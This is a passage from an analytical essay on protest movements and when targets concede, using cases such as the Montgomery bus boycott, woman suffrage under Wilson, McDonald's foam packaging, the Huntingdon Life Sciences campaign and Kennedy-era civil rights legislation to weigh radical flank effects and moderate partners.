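Montgomery City Lines ran the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, and most of its passengers were Black. In *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, Young counts the boycott that began there in December 1955 among those that imposed major costs on white business owners. White passengers had no rival bus line to switch to if the company integrated. In April 1956, after a Supreme Court decision that seemed to outlaw segregated buses, the company announced that its drivers would stop enforcing segregation. The city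 then obtained a state court order to prevent this, so the company was willing to concede but unable to.

The Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, faced high costs whether it kept its lunch counter segregated or integrated it. Black customers shopped throughout the store but could not sit at the counter, and the managers feared that white customers would leave if the counter was integrated. After four Black students began a sit-in on 1 February 1960, the store closed the counter for a time, reopened it on a segregated basis and integrated it in July. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) uses Woolworth's losses during the sit-ins as an example of what protest can cost a firm.

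In San Antonio, Texas, Woolworth's integrated its lunch counter in March 1960, before any sit-in there. Only about 7% of the city's residents were Black, so a boycott would have hurt less than in Greensboro. White opposition was also weaker, and seven stores integrated together, so white customers had fewer segregated counters to move to. However, young members of the NAACP had threatened sit-ins, so the store was arguably an accommodator. The contrast with Greensboro suggests that local costs mattered more than the attitudes of the company's head office.

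Lester Maddox, who owned the Pickrick restaurant in Atlanta, had no Black customers to lose, and his white customers admired his defence of segregation. In July 1964 he drove away would-be Black customers with a pistol in his hand. He later closed the restaurant rather than integrate it.

Much of the concession cost came from other white people. Luders (2012), in *Local Struggles*, describes some who fiercely opposed civil rights gains and others who were cautiously willing to support concessions. Luders explains local outcomes by how these groups interacted with the movement's targets. Business owners were also divided. Fletcher and Lovelace (2024) observe that segregation was good business for some firms, and that people who urged companies to desegregate voluntarily said it would help avoid federal intervention. Russell and Lamme, in *Business Responses to the Civil Rights Movement*, found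 that businesses were slow to respond and took a public stand only after the riots of the mid-1960s.

Evidence from many southern cities fits Luders's account. Sit-ins greatly increased the chance that a city's businesses would desegregate, and desegregation was more common where opposition was weak and Black residents had economic leverage. It also spread between nearby cities, perhaps because owners were less afraid of being the only ones to concede once businesses in a neighboring city had done so.

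A moderate partner probably matters most to vacillators. Accommodators lose little by conceding, with or without a deal, and resisters gain little from ending protests that barely hurt them. Vacillators stand to lose a lot whether they concede or hold out, so an assurance that the protests will stop may persuade them to concede. Downtown merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, were in roughly this position in 1963.

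However, concessions do not always reduce protest. Piazza and Perretti (2019) studied protests against American nuclear plants and found that the cancellation of a reactor was associated with more antinuclear protest. This substantial victory encouraged activists, who stayed mobilised even though the threat had receded. A company that foresees this has less reason to concede, even if the concession itself is cheap.

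### Tests of pressure and setting together

Daniel Cress and David Snow (2000) compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. Their data, described in R Documentation's *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*, record whether each organisation had six advantages:

- the capacity to survive as an organisation
- disruptive tactics
- sympathetic allies
- support from the city
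- a clear account of the problem
- a clear account of the remedy

Cress and Snow looked for combinations of conditions that went with success, which could mean representation in decisions, resources for the organisation, new rights or practical relief such as shelter. They found several, and how much disruptive tactics helped depended on the political setting. Viable organisations with a persuasive account of the problem and its remedy did best.

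The result supports the idea that tactics and receptivity work together, but the number of cases is small. Six advantages, each present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and 15 organisations can show at most 15 of them. A different outcome for one or two organisations could therefore add or remove a route. The study also suggests that both a movement's competence and the attitudes of the people it targets matter.

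Marco Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004) covers ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. It compares three models of how protest affects policy, which Kolb also describes. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy on its own. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over the public or influential allies, who then bring about the change. In the joint-effect model, protest works only when the public or allies are favourable at the same time.

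Giugni's results favoured the joint-effect model, although the effects were generally limited and were weakest for the peace movement. Kolb notes that the evidence on public opinion and nuclear policy in particular was weak. Giugni measured some outcomes by levels of public spending, which can miss concessions such as a new regulation or a cancelled project. Protest on its own explained little, which is the important point for the claim about elites.

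Kolb studied nuclear policy in 18 wealthy democracies before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, including countries with weak antinuclear movements, which earlier researchers had tended to ignore. He scored the degree of conflict within and between political parties, from united support for nuclear power to open disagreement between major parties. Elite conflict, public opinion, political institutions and the size of the demand all influenced how far governments cut back their nuclear programmes. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, movements opposed plans for a first nuclear programme, whereas movements elsewhere usually had to persuade governments to abandon plants they had already paid for. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was lower in those four countries.

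### The objection that "opportunity" explains everything

Goodwin and Jasper argue that scholars have stretched the idea of political opportunity until it explains very little. If opportunity includes everything that might help a movement, the claim that movements need opportunities is trivially true. If it includes only a few political factors, such as McAdam's four, many movements arise without them. Gay rights activism, for example, grew rapidly after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, although Richard Nixon's election a few months earlier had made national politics less favourable. Researchers tend to escape this dilemma by adding factors to suit each case. Goodwin and Jasper cite a study of the American movement for peace in Central America that treated President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the activists opposed his policies there.

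Most of their examples concern how movements begin, but they say scholars also apply the label in retrospect to whatever helped a movement reach its goals. Analysts risk identifying elite receptivity in the same way, since someone who knows that a minister gave way can nearly always find a sympathetic adviser to explain it.

Goodwin and Jasper also object that McAdam combines the state's capacity for repression with its decision to use it. They point out that the American government has far more capacity for repression than it had a century ago but is less likely to send troops against strikers. Their criticism supports treating ability and willingness separately, because capacity can stay the same for decades while intentions change within a week.

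Meyer and Minkoff replied that researchers should specify opportunities more carefully instead of abandoning the idea. They used yearly data on the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985 to explain the number of protests, the number of new organisations and policy as separate outcomes, measuring policy by federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights. They also compared an account of how opportunities work based on structural changes, such as Black voter registration and the party balance in Congress, with one based mainly on signals that activists could see, such as a favourable mention of civil rights in the president's annual address.

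The same conditions did not explain all three outcomes. The commission's budget was higher after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s, in years with more protest, and under Democratic presidents. A Democratic president added about $1.2 million a year, in 1982 dollars, to an average budget of about $7.8 million. None of the signals had a clear effect on the budget, and neither did the Democratic majority in Congress or the number of close elections. These failures are useful because they show that a list of opportunities can be shown to be wrong if researchers say in advance how they will measure them.

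The positive results are less secure. Without controls, protest and the budget were negatively correlated (−0.51), because spending was highest in the 1970s, after protest had declined. Protest had a positive effect only after Meyer and Minkoff controlled for other influences, using eight explanatory variables and 31 years of data. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, adds that one agency's budget is a very narrow measure of what the civil rights movement achieved. Meyer and Minkoff also estimated the effects of protest and of a Democratic president separately, so their results don't show whether protest worked better under a sympathetic president, as the claim about elites predicts.

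### Indicators that can be checked in advance

To avoid explaining outcomes only after the fact, an analyst can assess receptivity before the target responds. Measures like Kolb's are a good starting point because party disagreement and opinion polls are on record before a decision. The following indicators also draw on Kriesi's distinctions and the cost comparisons above.

| Condition | What to check | How it can mislead |
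|---|---|---|
| Ability | Whether the target has legal authority to grant the demand | A higher authority may overrule it |
| Ability | How many other people or bodies must agree | Informal vetoes may not appear in any rulebook |
| Ability | Whether the target has carried out similar changes before | The new demand may be much more expensive |
| Ability | What the target would lose to rivals that do not follow | Targets have a reason to exaggerate this loss |
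| Willingness | Private letters, minutes or testimony written before the decision | They may become public only years later |
| Willingness | Open disagreement among leaders about the demand itself | Leaders may disagree only about tactics |
| Willingness | Allies who have voted, spent money or risked their position for the demand | They may have little influence over the decision |
| Willingness | How the target has treated earlier challengers | New leaders may break with past practice |

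The table omits meetings and sympathetic statements because the target gives up so little by offering them. In Eisinger's study, officials were nearly four times as likely to talk to protesters as to concede anything. A statement is better evidence if it requires a sacrifice from the speaker, such as losing a faction's support or committing money that would be hard to withdraw.

The analyst should also write down a prediction and should not add up the indicators, because strength in one condition cannot make up for weakness in the other. By May 1956, for example, Montgomery City Lines had announced that it would stop enforcing segregation, which is strong evidence of willingness. But the city had a court order against the company, so the correct prediction was that the buses would remain segregated until someone with authority over the city intervened. They remained segregated until December,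 when a Supreme Court ruling took effect.

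## What makes a moderate group an acceptable partner

A target that is able and willing to concede still needs a group it can settle with. Five tests cover what that group has to offer:

1. The target's leaders can deal with the group openly without damaging their own reputation.
2. The group's demand is specific, and the target has the power to grant it.
3. The group speaks for people who matter to the target, such as voters, customers or employees.
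4. The group can end or reduce the pressure, or it can certify that the target has complied.
5. The group is independent enough for other people to believe the deal.

The fourth test allows for certification because moderates often cannot call off the disruption. If customers trust an environmental group's judgement, for example, its approval may shrink the audience for other groups' pickets. Approval has this effect only if the group could have withheld it, so a group that depends on the target's money is a poor partner.

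### Carrie Chapman Catt and President Wilson

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, two organisations were campaigning for a constitutional amendment to give women the vote. The National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA), led by Carrie Chapman Catt, claimed two million members and lobbied politely. The National Woman's Party (NWP), led by Alice Paul, was much smaller and held the party in power responsible for the lack of progress. From 10 January 1917, its members stood outside the White House with banners addressed to President Woodrow Wilson. In June, they used a banner to tell a visiting Russian delegation that America was not a democracy. *Woodrow Wilson's conversion experience* (Behn, 2004) describes how crowds tore up the banners, police arrested the women, and the authorities force-fed prisoners who went on hunger strike.

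Wilson told a campaign worker in 1911 that he was "definitely and irreconcilably opposed" to votes for women. By 1916 he accepted women's suffrage but wanted each state to decide. Lunardini and Knock argue in *Woodrow Wilson and Woman Suffrage* (1980) that he could make concessions to Catt that year without seeming to give in to Paul, who was threatening to turn women voters in the western states against his party.

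Catt's association, NAWSA, made itself easy to help by asking for small, specific things, such as a letter congratulating North Dakota on a suffrage law, or a word with the congressman who could set up a separate House committee on suffrage. In June 1918, Catt wrote a sentence for Wilson to add to a public letter, and he inserted it verbatim. Bunk's *She Asked President Woodrow Wilson For 22 Suffrage "Favors." She Got 21* reports that Wilson granted 21 of her 22 requests. NAWSA also held off pressing Wilson for the federal amendment while Congress was dealing with urgent war bills.

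NAWSA did less well on the fourth test. The head of its New York campaign told Wilson that suffragists had no control over the pickets, so it was uncertain at best how much of the disruption a deal with NAWSA would end. NAWSA instead offered him a respectable reason to change his position. Its leaders had voted 63 to 13 in February 1917 to support the government if war came, and Wilson could present suffrage as a reward for women's war work.

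On 9 January 1918, Wilson advised a group of House Democrats to vote for the amendment. It passed the next day by 274 votes to 136, exactly the two-thirds majority it needed, and Lunardini and Knock found that all twelve Democrats who had met him voted in favour. Catt now had the president's support, but the Senate could still block the amendment. On 30 September 1918, he asked the Senate in person to pass it, but it fell two votes short. It failed again in February 1919 before passing in June.

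Historians disagree about how much the pickets contributed. Sara Hunter Graham argues that they directly caused Wilson to endorse the amendment. Northeastern University's *How suffragist Alice Paul outmaneuvered President Woodrow Wilson* similarly says that he gave in after years of protest. Behn disputes Graham's work and concludes that the pickets were little more than an annoyance to Wilson and hurt the cause. In the NWP's own papers, letters against the picketing outnumber letters in favour by nearly three to one, but these reflect the views of the party's supporters and are not evidence of what Wilson feared.

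Wilson's own dealings suggest that the pickets had some effect. In July 1917 he proposed that newspapers print only a "bare colorless chronicle" of the protests. The same month, police arrested a picketer who had recently been a dinner guest at the White House. Wilson asked her husband for advice, and the two men discussed treating suffrage as an emergency war measure. In early November, NAWSA's lobbyist, Helen Gardener, asked Wilson to receive a delegation before a large NWP demonstration planned for the 10th, arguing that an earlier meeting with NAWSA would help to smother the demonstration's publicity. Wilson agreed. Catt told reporters afterwards that Wilson would try to get the amendment through the coming session of Congress.

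Gardener's request is the best evidence that the radicals helped the moderates, because she made it before Wilson had committed himself. It suggests that the pickets affected when he met Catt, but not that they changed his mind. Other events could have changed it. New York's voters approved woman suffrage the same month, and Behn counts eight new suffrage states in 1917, whose members of Congress now had to consider women's votes.

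Wilson told senators that the voices of "foolish and intemperate agitators" did not reach him at all, according to the text of his speech in the U.S. Senate's *Equal Suffrage*. His own explanations don't settle whether the pickets influenced him, because a president who had given in to them would also have had good reason to deny it.

### McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund

McDonald's began using polystyrene foam for environmental reasons. According to a case study from WDI Publishing, research the company commissioned in the 1970s found plastic preferable to coated paperboard. But by the late 1980s, its foam "clamshell" burger container had become a symbol of waste.

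The pressure came from grassroots groups. Vermonters Organized for Clean Up picketed restaurants in August 1987, and the Citizen's Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste then coordinated a national campaign. Brian Lipsett, who had worked for the Clearinghouse, described the campaign under oath in *McLibel Trial Testimony on Polystyrene* (1994). Supporters mailed foam packaging to Shelby Yastrow, a McDonald's vice president, using address labels the organisers had sent them. Local governments also began to ban foam, and Yastrow gave the campaigners a five-page list of places that had bans or were considering them.

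The Clearinghouse had a chance to become the partner itself. In 1989 Yastrow met its representatives at a Washington hotel and made two promises, and they agreed not to picket the opening of McDonald's 10,000th restaurant. After the opening, Lipsett testified, McDonald's refused to meet the activists. They had shown that they could stop the pressure, as the fourth test requires, but they stopped it before McDonald's had given up the foam.

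The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group of lawyers, scientists and economists, also approached McDonald's in 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*. The two set up a joint task force the following year. The terms protected both sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald’s to Do Away With Foam Packages*, McDonald's could not pay EDF or use its name in promotion, and did not have to take its advice.

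In late October 1990, McDonald's told EDF that it planned to expand foam recycling, then running in about 1,000 restaurants, nationwide. EDF's director, Fred Krupp, replied that he would publicly refuse to endorse it. EDF staff argued that paper packaging would work just as well and take up 90% less space. Recycling bins would also miss the 60% of packages that customers carried out of the restaurants. On 1 November, McDonald's announced that it would phase out its foam clamshells.

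Peter Montague, who edited a newsletter for grassroots environmentalists, objected to the credit EDF received, writing in *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure From Kids* (1990) that the company brought EDF in "only at the bitter end when the jig was up." There is good evidence that grassroots pressure mattered. Ed Rensi, the president of McDonald's American operations, said that some studies found foam environmentally sound but that customers "just don't feel good about it." Lipsett added that in 1991 McDonald's was still using foam in Germany, where it had not faced a comparable campaign, although as a campaigner he had reason to stress the comparison.

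But Montague's account doesn't explain why, only days before the announcement, McDonald's was preparing to keep the foam and recycle it. The grassroots campaign had probably pressured the company into doing something, while EDF influenced which alternative it chose. Yastrow told the Los Angeles Times that EDF's staff could predict how environmentalists would react because "they have a finger on the pulse there." GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995) notes that Burger King and Wendy's did not use foam for their sandwiches, so competition was not an obstacle to dropping it either.

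EDF was the moderate group because of its methods. It does not quite fit the usual description of a moderate partner as a group that settles for less than the radicals' main demand. EDF held out for the end of the clamshell, and the Clearinghouse ended its campaign soon after the announcement.

### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest animal-testing contractor. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) distinguishes an open faction, centred on the organisation SHAC UK, from an underground one. The open faction held demonstrations and wrote letters. Underground activists set fire to cars, broke windows and threatened people connected with Huntingdon.

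Nobody negotiated a settlement. SHAC UK was moderate only by comparison with the underground activists, and it wanted Huntingdon closed as much as they did. Management could not meet that demand without shutting down the company.

Huntingdon itself conceded nothing, but more than 250 other companies gave in and cut their ties with it. In July 2001 Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy when the British government enabled the Bank of England to rescue it. Activists using similar methods had already closed several smaller businesses, including a beagle breeder in 1997 and a cat farm in 1999.

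Ellefsen (2018), in *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects*, examined how the radicals' influence differed between companies, the state and the public. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*, many companies said they had left Huntingdon for ethical reasons, but Huntingdon's managers said they had left mainly out of fear. The managers were not neutral, but companies began to return once the police had weakened the radicals, which would have been less likely if their objections had been ethical. The violence that frightened companies also turned the public against the campaign and made it easier for the government to suppress it. On 1 May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in three countries and arrested SHAC UK's founders. The campaign ended in 2014.

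More than 250 concessions without a moderate partner are serious evidence against the idea that a target always needs one. The companies probably did not need a partner because each faced a small, clear demand. Dropping one client hurt a company less than becoming a target, anyone could check whether it had done so, and a company that complied could expect the activists to move on. No group had to negotiate the terms or certify the result. A partner matters more when a concession is complicated or hard for outsiders to verify, or when the target needs to justify it in public. The companies' return also suggests that concessions made only out of fear may not last once the fear passes.

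### How partnerships fail

Co-optation means giving a group access or status in place of the change it sought. It can look much like the early stages of a successful partnership. In 1917 Catt dined with Wilson and accepted a post on a government committee for women's war work, while the federal amendment made no visible progress. Behn shows that NAWSA kept up its state campaigns and sent press releases to 6,000 newspapers, though Paul believed for the rest of her life that it had abandoned suffrage for the war. By January 1918 NAWSA's access had also helped produce a House suffrage committee and the president's endorsement.

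The Clearinghouse got less from its 1989 meeting. McDonald's kept the clamshell and offered to recycle foam, an offer the campaigners regarded as a publicity exercise. Moderates with access are co-opted if the target never has to give up anything it wanted to keep. They can protect themselves by setting a date to leave if nothing has changed.

Moderates may also lose their own supporters. NAWSA's publicity director resigned over its support for the war and joined the NWP, as did its leader in Wisconsin. NAWSA had two million members and could absorb such losses. The NWP was losing people too, including Elizabeth Kent, a member of its executive committee, who resigned in July 1917 because she could not accept its methods. A small group that loses its most active members may still be able to negotiate with the target but no longer represent anyone the target needs to satisfy.

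Sometimes the target treats moderates and radicals as the same people. British police could not easily find the underground activists, so they pursued SHAC UK's organisers. The factions did overlap. SHAC UK researched and published most of the targets, and the trials showed that some of its members had also taken part in underground actions. But Ellefsen (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences*, found that repression made matters worse for the companies it was meant to protect, radicalised some activists and discouraged lawful protest.

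A target with a moderate partner has a reason to distinguish that partner from the radicals. Before New York's 1917 suffrage referendum, some men said they would vote against it because of the pickets. Wilson wrote to Catt that he hoped the pickets would not influence any voter, and she sent the letter to the newspapers.

A settlement may also be too weak to matter. In August 1987, McDonald's told its suppliers to stop making foam with CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. EDF and other environmental groups joined the packaging industry in announcing a substitute, HCFC-22, which did less damage but still some. The Clearinghouse criticised EDF for taking part, because the foam remained. McDonald's then advertised its packaging as "CFC-free" on its placemats, although the environmental groups said they had specifically rejected calling HCFC-22 "not a CFC." The grassroots campaign continued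 until 1990. EDF later refused to let McDonald's use its name in promotion, which prevented this kind of misuse.

### Whether the target wants moderates to denounce radicals

Moderates who denounce the radicals are easier for a target to deal with in public, but the denunciation may also reduce the pressure on the target by showing that the radicals are isolated.

Wilson's officials plainly valued NAWSA's distance from the NWP. In July 1917 Catt published a letter saying that NAWSA represented 98% of organised suffragists and opposed the picketing. That November, George Creel, who ran the government's wartime information committee, advised Wilson not to receive the NWP. Creel wrote that Catt and her predecessor, Anna Howard Shaw, spoke for the movement, while the NWP "deserves no recognition." Catt had described the two organisations in similar terms.

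The argument for moderates staying silent about radical tactics comes from the Huntingdon campaign. Moderates officially kept their distance from the underground activists but generally did not condemn them, and Faunalytics reports that this unity preserved the intimidation the campaign depended on. Whether moderates approve of the threats matters little to a supplier that only wants them to stop, but it matters much more to an elected official who has to defend a deal to voters. This may be why silence was useful against companies and dangerous when the state became involved.

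The target will also compare what moderates say with what they do. In February 2001, attackers struck Huntingdon's chief executive with a pick-axe handle and assaulted its marketing director. SHAC UK's spokesperson condemned the assaults, but the organisation kept choosing and publicising targets. The condemnation therefore gave the authorities little reason to treat SHAC UK as a separate movement.

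Denouncing radicals does not necessarily remove the pressure they create. The NWP did not depend on NAWSA for money or permission, and it kept picketing for months after Catt's letter. Gardener could therefore condemn the pickets and still use their next demonstration as a reason for Wilson to meet her. EDF may not have needed to denounce anyone, because the grassroots campaigners had already disagreed with it publicly.

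### A checklist for any candidate

A target has little to negotiate with a group whose demand it cannot grant, however respectable the group is. Weakness on the other criteria makes a group a less acceptable partner but doesn't necessarily rule it out.

1. Could the target's leaders announce a meeting with the group without having to apologise for it?
2. Can the group state its demand in a sentence, and does the target have the authority to grant it?
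3. Which voters, customers or employees would notice if the group approved of the target's conduct, or objected to it?
4. What pressure could the group call off? If it controls none, would its approval change how other people treat the target?
5. Who pays the group, and has it ever publicly refused the target something it wanted?
6. Would most of the group's members stay if it accepted the deal on offer?
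7. What will the target have changed by a fixed date, who will check, and what will the group do if nothing has happened?

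## Federal concessions to civil rights leaders in the 1960s

The claim about elites rests mainly on three laws that the US Congress passed in 1964, 1965 and 1968. Few people foresaw them in the 1950s. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), civil rights bills usually died without a vote in Senate committees that southern Democrats chaired. If a serious bill reached the floor, southern senators could filibuster it by talking until its supporters gave up.

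Civil rights leaders sought concessions from both the president and Congress. A president could propose a law or send troops, but only Congress could pass the law, and ending a Senate filibuster required the support of two thirds of the senators voting.

The movement was also divided. The NAACP and the National Urban League preferred lawsuits, lobbying and talks with employers. Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) organised mass nonviolent protest. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) took greater risks and had less patience with officials. The Nation of Islam, whose members the press called Black Muslims, was outside this coalition and rejected integration. Its best-known speaker, Malcolm X, supported armed self-defence.

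### Voter registration as an alternative to protest

In May 1961, CORE sent Black and white passengers through the South by bus to test court rulings against segregated terminals. White mobs burned one bus and beat passengers in at least three cities. *Inside the Kennedy White House, 1963*, historian Kent Germany's guide to President John F. Kennedy's secret recordings, says these Freedom Riders got out of Alabama through a bargain in which Mississippi would protect them until it could arrest them. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wanted to get activists "into the courts and out of the streets."

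The administration encouraged private foundations to pay for voter registration instead. The resulting Voter Education Project began in 1962 and gave grants to all the main organisations, including CORE and SNCC. Registration suited the administration's powers. Burke Marshall, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, recalled in *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with Burke Marshall* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that in 1961 the department had statutory authority only on voting rights. Registration also suited Kennedy's party, and SNCC's James Forman, cited in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, saw the project as a way to register Democratic voters.

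The government made this offer to radicals as well as moderates, hoping to change the radicals' tactics. SNCC nearly split over it in August 1961, then created separate wings for direct action and voter registration. The distinction made little difference in Mississippi, where white officials also jailed and beat people for registering voters. The project helped register more than half a million people across the South, but it didn't end the demonstrations.

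The Freedom Riders also won a concession without a moderate partner. In September 1961, at Robert Kennedy's request, the Interstate Commerce Commission banned segregation in bus terminals. The commission could do this by issuing an order, so nobody had to negotiate terms or promise calm in return.

### Birmingham and its settlement

In September 1962, merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, promised local Black leaders that they would take down the racial signs in their stores, and the leaders suspended demonstrations. King (1963) recounts in *Letter From a Birmingham Jail* that a few signs came down briefly and then went back up. The SCLC joined the local movement for a new campaign the following April, timed for the Easter shopping season.

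King wrote "Letter from Birmingham Jail" to white clergymen who had called his protests untimely. He described himself as standing between Black people who had adjusted to segregation and black nationalists such as the Nation of Islam. He warned that if white people dismissed nonviolent protesters as rabble-rousers, millions of Black Americans would turn to black nationalism, which would lead to a "frightening racial nightmare." This is a plain statement of the logic of the positive radical flank effect, in which the threat of radicals gives elites a reason to work with moderates.

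But King also wrote that nonviolent direct action creates a crisis that forces a community to negotiate. By this account, the SCLC created its own pressure and did not need a more radical group. The letter probably had little influence on the merchants, because it reached a wide public only after they had settled.

In early May, thousands of people, many of them children, marched in Birmingham. The police commissioner, Bull Connor, used dogs and fire hoses against them. By 7 May white business leaders had agreed to negotiate, and on 10 May they promised to begin desegregating downtown stores and to hire more Black workers. The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday* attributes their change of mind to disorder and falling profits.

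Within Birmingham, King was the radical, and the merchants preferred to talk to local Black businessmen and professionals, although no agreement could hold without him. The Nation of Islam played almost no part. Birmingham therefore fits the radical flank claim at the local level only if we count the SCLC's own marches as radical pressure.

### What Kennedy's advisers said about militants

Kennedy's position on civil rights legislation changed within weeks. In February 1963 he had proposed a few weak measures on voting and schools. On 4 May, according to The New York Sun's *New Tape Shows a Different Side of JFK*, when a visitor mentioned a newspaper photograph of a police dog attacking a Black teenager in Birmingham, Kennedy snapped that no federal law could do anything about it. On 11 June he announced on television a bill that would ban segregation in hotels, restaurants and other public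 accommodations.

The night after the Birmingham settlement, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at a motel that King used. Black crowds fought the police for several hours. At a White House meeting on 12 May, President Kennedy wondered whether Black Muslims had planted the bombs, which Robert Kennedy thought unlikely. Marshall feared that if the settlement collapsed, Black residents would become "uncontrollable." Robert Kennedy argued that Black people around the country might turn to the Black Muslims' ideas if they felt abandoned, and that federal action would prevent some of this. That day, the president publicly asked Birmingham's citizens to live up to the standards that "their responsible leaders" had set in the agreement.

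This is the best evidence in the case for a preemptive concession, because officials gave the reason in private, before they had decided on a bill. On 12 May, however, the immediate question was whether to send troops. The advisers discussed legislation in detail eight days later and agreed that it had to cover public accommodations. King was not yet a partner with whom President Kennedy could comfortably appear. At that second meeting, Kennedy complained that "everybody thinks he's our boy," meaning King, and compared receiving him at the White House to receiving Marx.

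The advisers kept bringing up the militants. Later in May, Robert Kennedy met the writer James Baldwin and other prominent Black figures, partly to ask why so many people were drawn to Malcolm X, according to HistoryNet. Half of the group walked out. Protests were spreading, with 758 demonstrations in the ten weeks after the Birmingham settlement. Meier (1963), a historian writing that summer, described a new willingness in the movement to jeer at policemen, meet violence with violence and demand total integration. Much of this radical flank had no organisation or leader that the government could have bargained with.

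Kennedy apparently saw the prospect of Black violence as a reason to act, but thought actual violence would make action impossible. In September 1963, four days after a bomb killed four girls in a Birmingham church, King told him that Black residents were near breaking point. Kennedy replied that if Black people began shooting at whites, "we lose," because Congress would do little without white support. *Civil Rights Tapes*, a selection of transcripts by the historian KC Johnson, includes the exchange.

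On 23 September 1963, President Kennedy met Birmingham's white leaders. The Miller Center's *We've Got to Make Progress in This Area* (2024) includes their conversation. He began to warn them about Black Americans losing confidence in the national government, but didn't finish the thought. He also said he didn't think "these fellows" could deliver, probably meaning the Black leaders he had met four days earlier. So he supported the civil rights bill despite doubting that his partners could restrain anyone.

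Kennedy then ranked the movement's demands by how much they would burden white southerners. Integrating secondary schools was hard, he said, but public accommodations were "nothing," partly because few Black people could afford a hotel. He was trying to reassure his visitors and may have exaggerated, but the ranking suggests he considered public accommodations, the main provision of his bill, a minor concession.

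### Turning the bill into a law

On 22 June, Kennedy told civil rights leaders that their planned march on Washington might lose him votes in Congress. A. Philip Randolph, the union leader who had proposed the march, answered that Black people were already in the streets. He was offering to steer the protest, arguing that it was better for disciplined organisations to lead it than for leaders who cared nothing for civil rights or nonviolence.

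White donors helped strengthen the moderates' position. The philanthropist Stephen Currier brought the leaders together in the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, which began work that June and distributed large donations. A spokesperson said it would help to "keep irresponsible elements from turning to violence." The NAACP, its separate legal defence fund and the Urban League together received 62% of the first $565,000. CORE received $100,000, the SCLC $50,000 and SNCC $15,000.

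The leaders kept civil disobedience out of the march, and SNCC's John Lewis removed from his speech a passage dismissing Kennedy's bill as too little and too late. Malcolm X later accused the leaders of being co-opted, saying that white power had bought them and taken over a march that might have shut down Washington. But the leaders obtained a stronger law than Kennedy had asked for, so they were not simply trading the movement's aims for access.

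The partnership also included the NAACP, which lobbied Congress much like the conservative flank in *Waves of Contention*. King was more like the bridging moderates in that paper, since he had standing both with officials and with people willing to go to jail.

The most difficult bargaining was between Kennedy and Congress. He needed about 60 Republican votes in the House to replace those of southern Democrats. Liberal Democrats wanted a stronger bill, which he feared would drive the Republicans away, and in October he helped defeat their version in committee. The final Act still added an employment commission, a ban on job discrimination against women, and the power to withhold federal money from institutions that discriminated. The Senate ended the southern filibuster on 10 June 1964 by 71 votes to 29, with 27 of the 33 Republicans in favour.

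Events that summer tested whether the moderates could restrain protest. After a riot in Harlem in July, King, Randolph, Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Whitney Young of the Urban League called for a pause in mass demonstrations until after the presidential election. Lewis and CORE's James Farmer refused to sign. The pause was valuable to the White House, but the leaders closest to it did not control the organisations most likely to keep demonstrating.

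### Haines's study of the money

The Council's accounts cover one pool of donations. In his 1984 article, Haines looked at the whole movement, studying the money that outsiders gave to seven organisations. From most moderate to most radical, they were:

1. National Urban League
2. NAACP
3. NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund
4. Southern Regional Council
5. SCLC
6. CORE
7. SNCC

According to Morgan's review of the later book, the income data cover 1952 to 1970. The article concentrates on the years from 1957. Haines counted gifts and grants from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, other organisations such as social clubs, and government as "exogenous income".

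The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, as SNCC and CORE embraced Black Power, their income fell while the moderates' continued to grow. Foundations, corporations and the federal government became more important as donors. Haines inferred from this timing that the radicals had made the moderates worth supporting. He suggested that part of the corporate elite wanted to calm the cities by meeting manageable demands, and that riots had persuaded donors who had not responded to years of nonviolent appeals.

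A 1966 newspaper survey, summarised in JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism*, independently shows the same split. Contributions to the SCLC fell from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million in 1966, and SNCC's New York office reported a drop of 40 to 45%, while contributions to the NAACP reached a new peak. One prominent donor had switched his support to the Urban League and another less militant group. The Rockefeller Archive Center likewise found that the Ford Foundation preferred established organisations in the late 1960s and gave its largest civil rights grants to the Urban League and the NAACP.

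The details raise two problems for Haines's inference. First, donors who switch organisations give moderates more money without increasing the movement's total, although the rise in that total suggests that much of the money was new. Second, the SCLC lost donations, as SNCC and CORE did, even though King rejected the Black Power slogan. Donors had apparently stopped regarding the government's best-known partner as a moderate. According to the 1966 survey, much of the decline was due to accusations of antisemitism against some militant groups, and a former CORE official said that some white people had been more generous when the campaigns were in the South.

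Haines's data are also weak. He estimated or could not find 46% of the outside income, and his seven organisations did not include the Nation of Islam or the Black Panthers, the groups he considered most threatening. A series with so many gaps can show a broad trend, but we should be cautious about matching its turning points to particular riots.

Increases in funding for civil rights organizations did not coincide with the passage of civil rights laws. In 1966, the NAACP received record donations, but Congress rejected the main civil rights bill.

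### Selma and the Voting Rights Act

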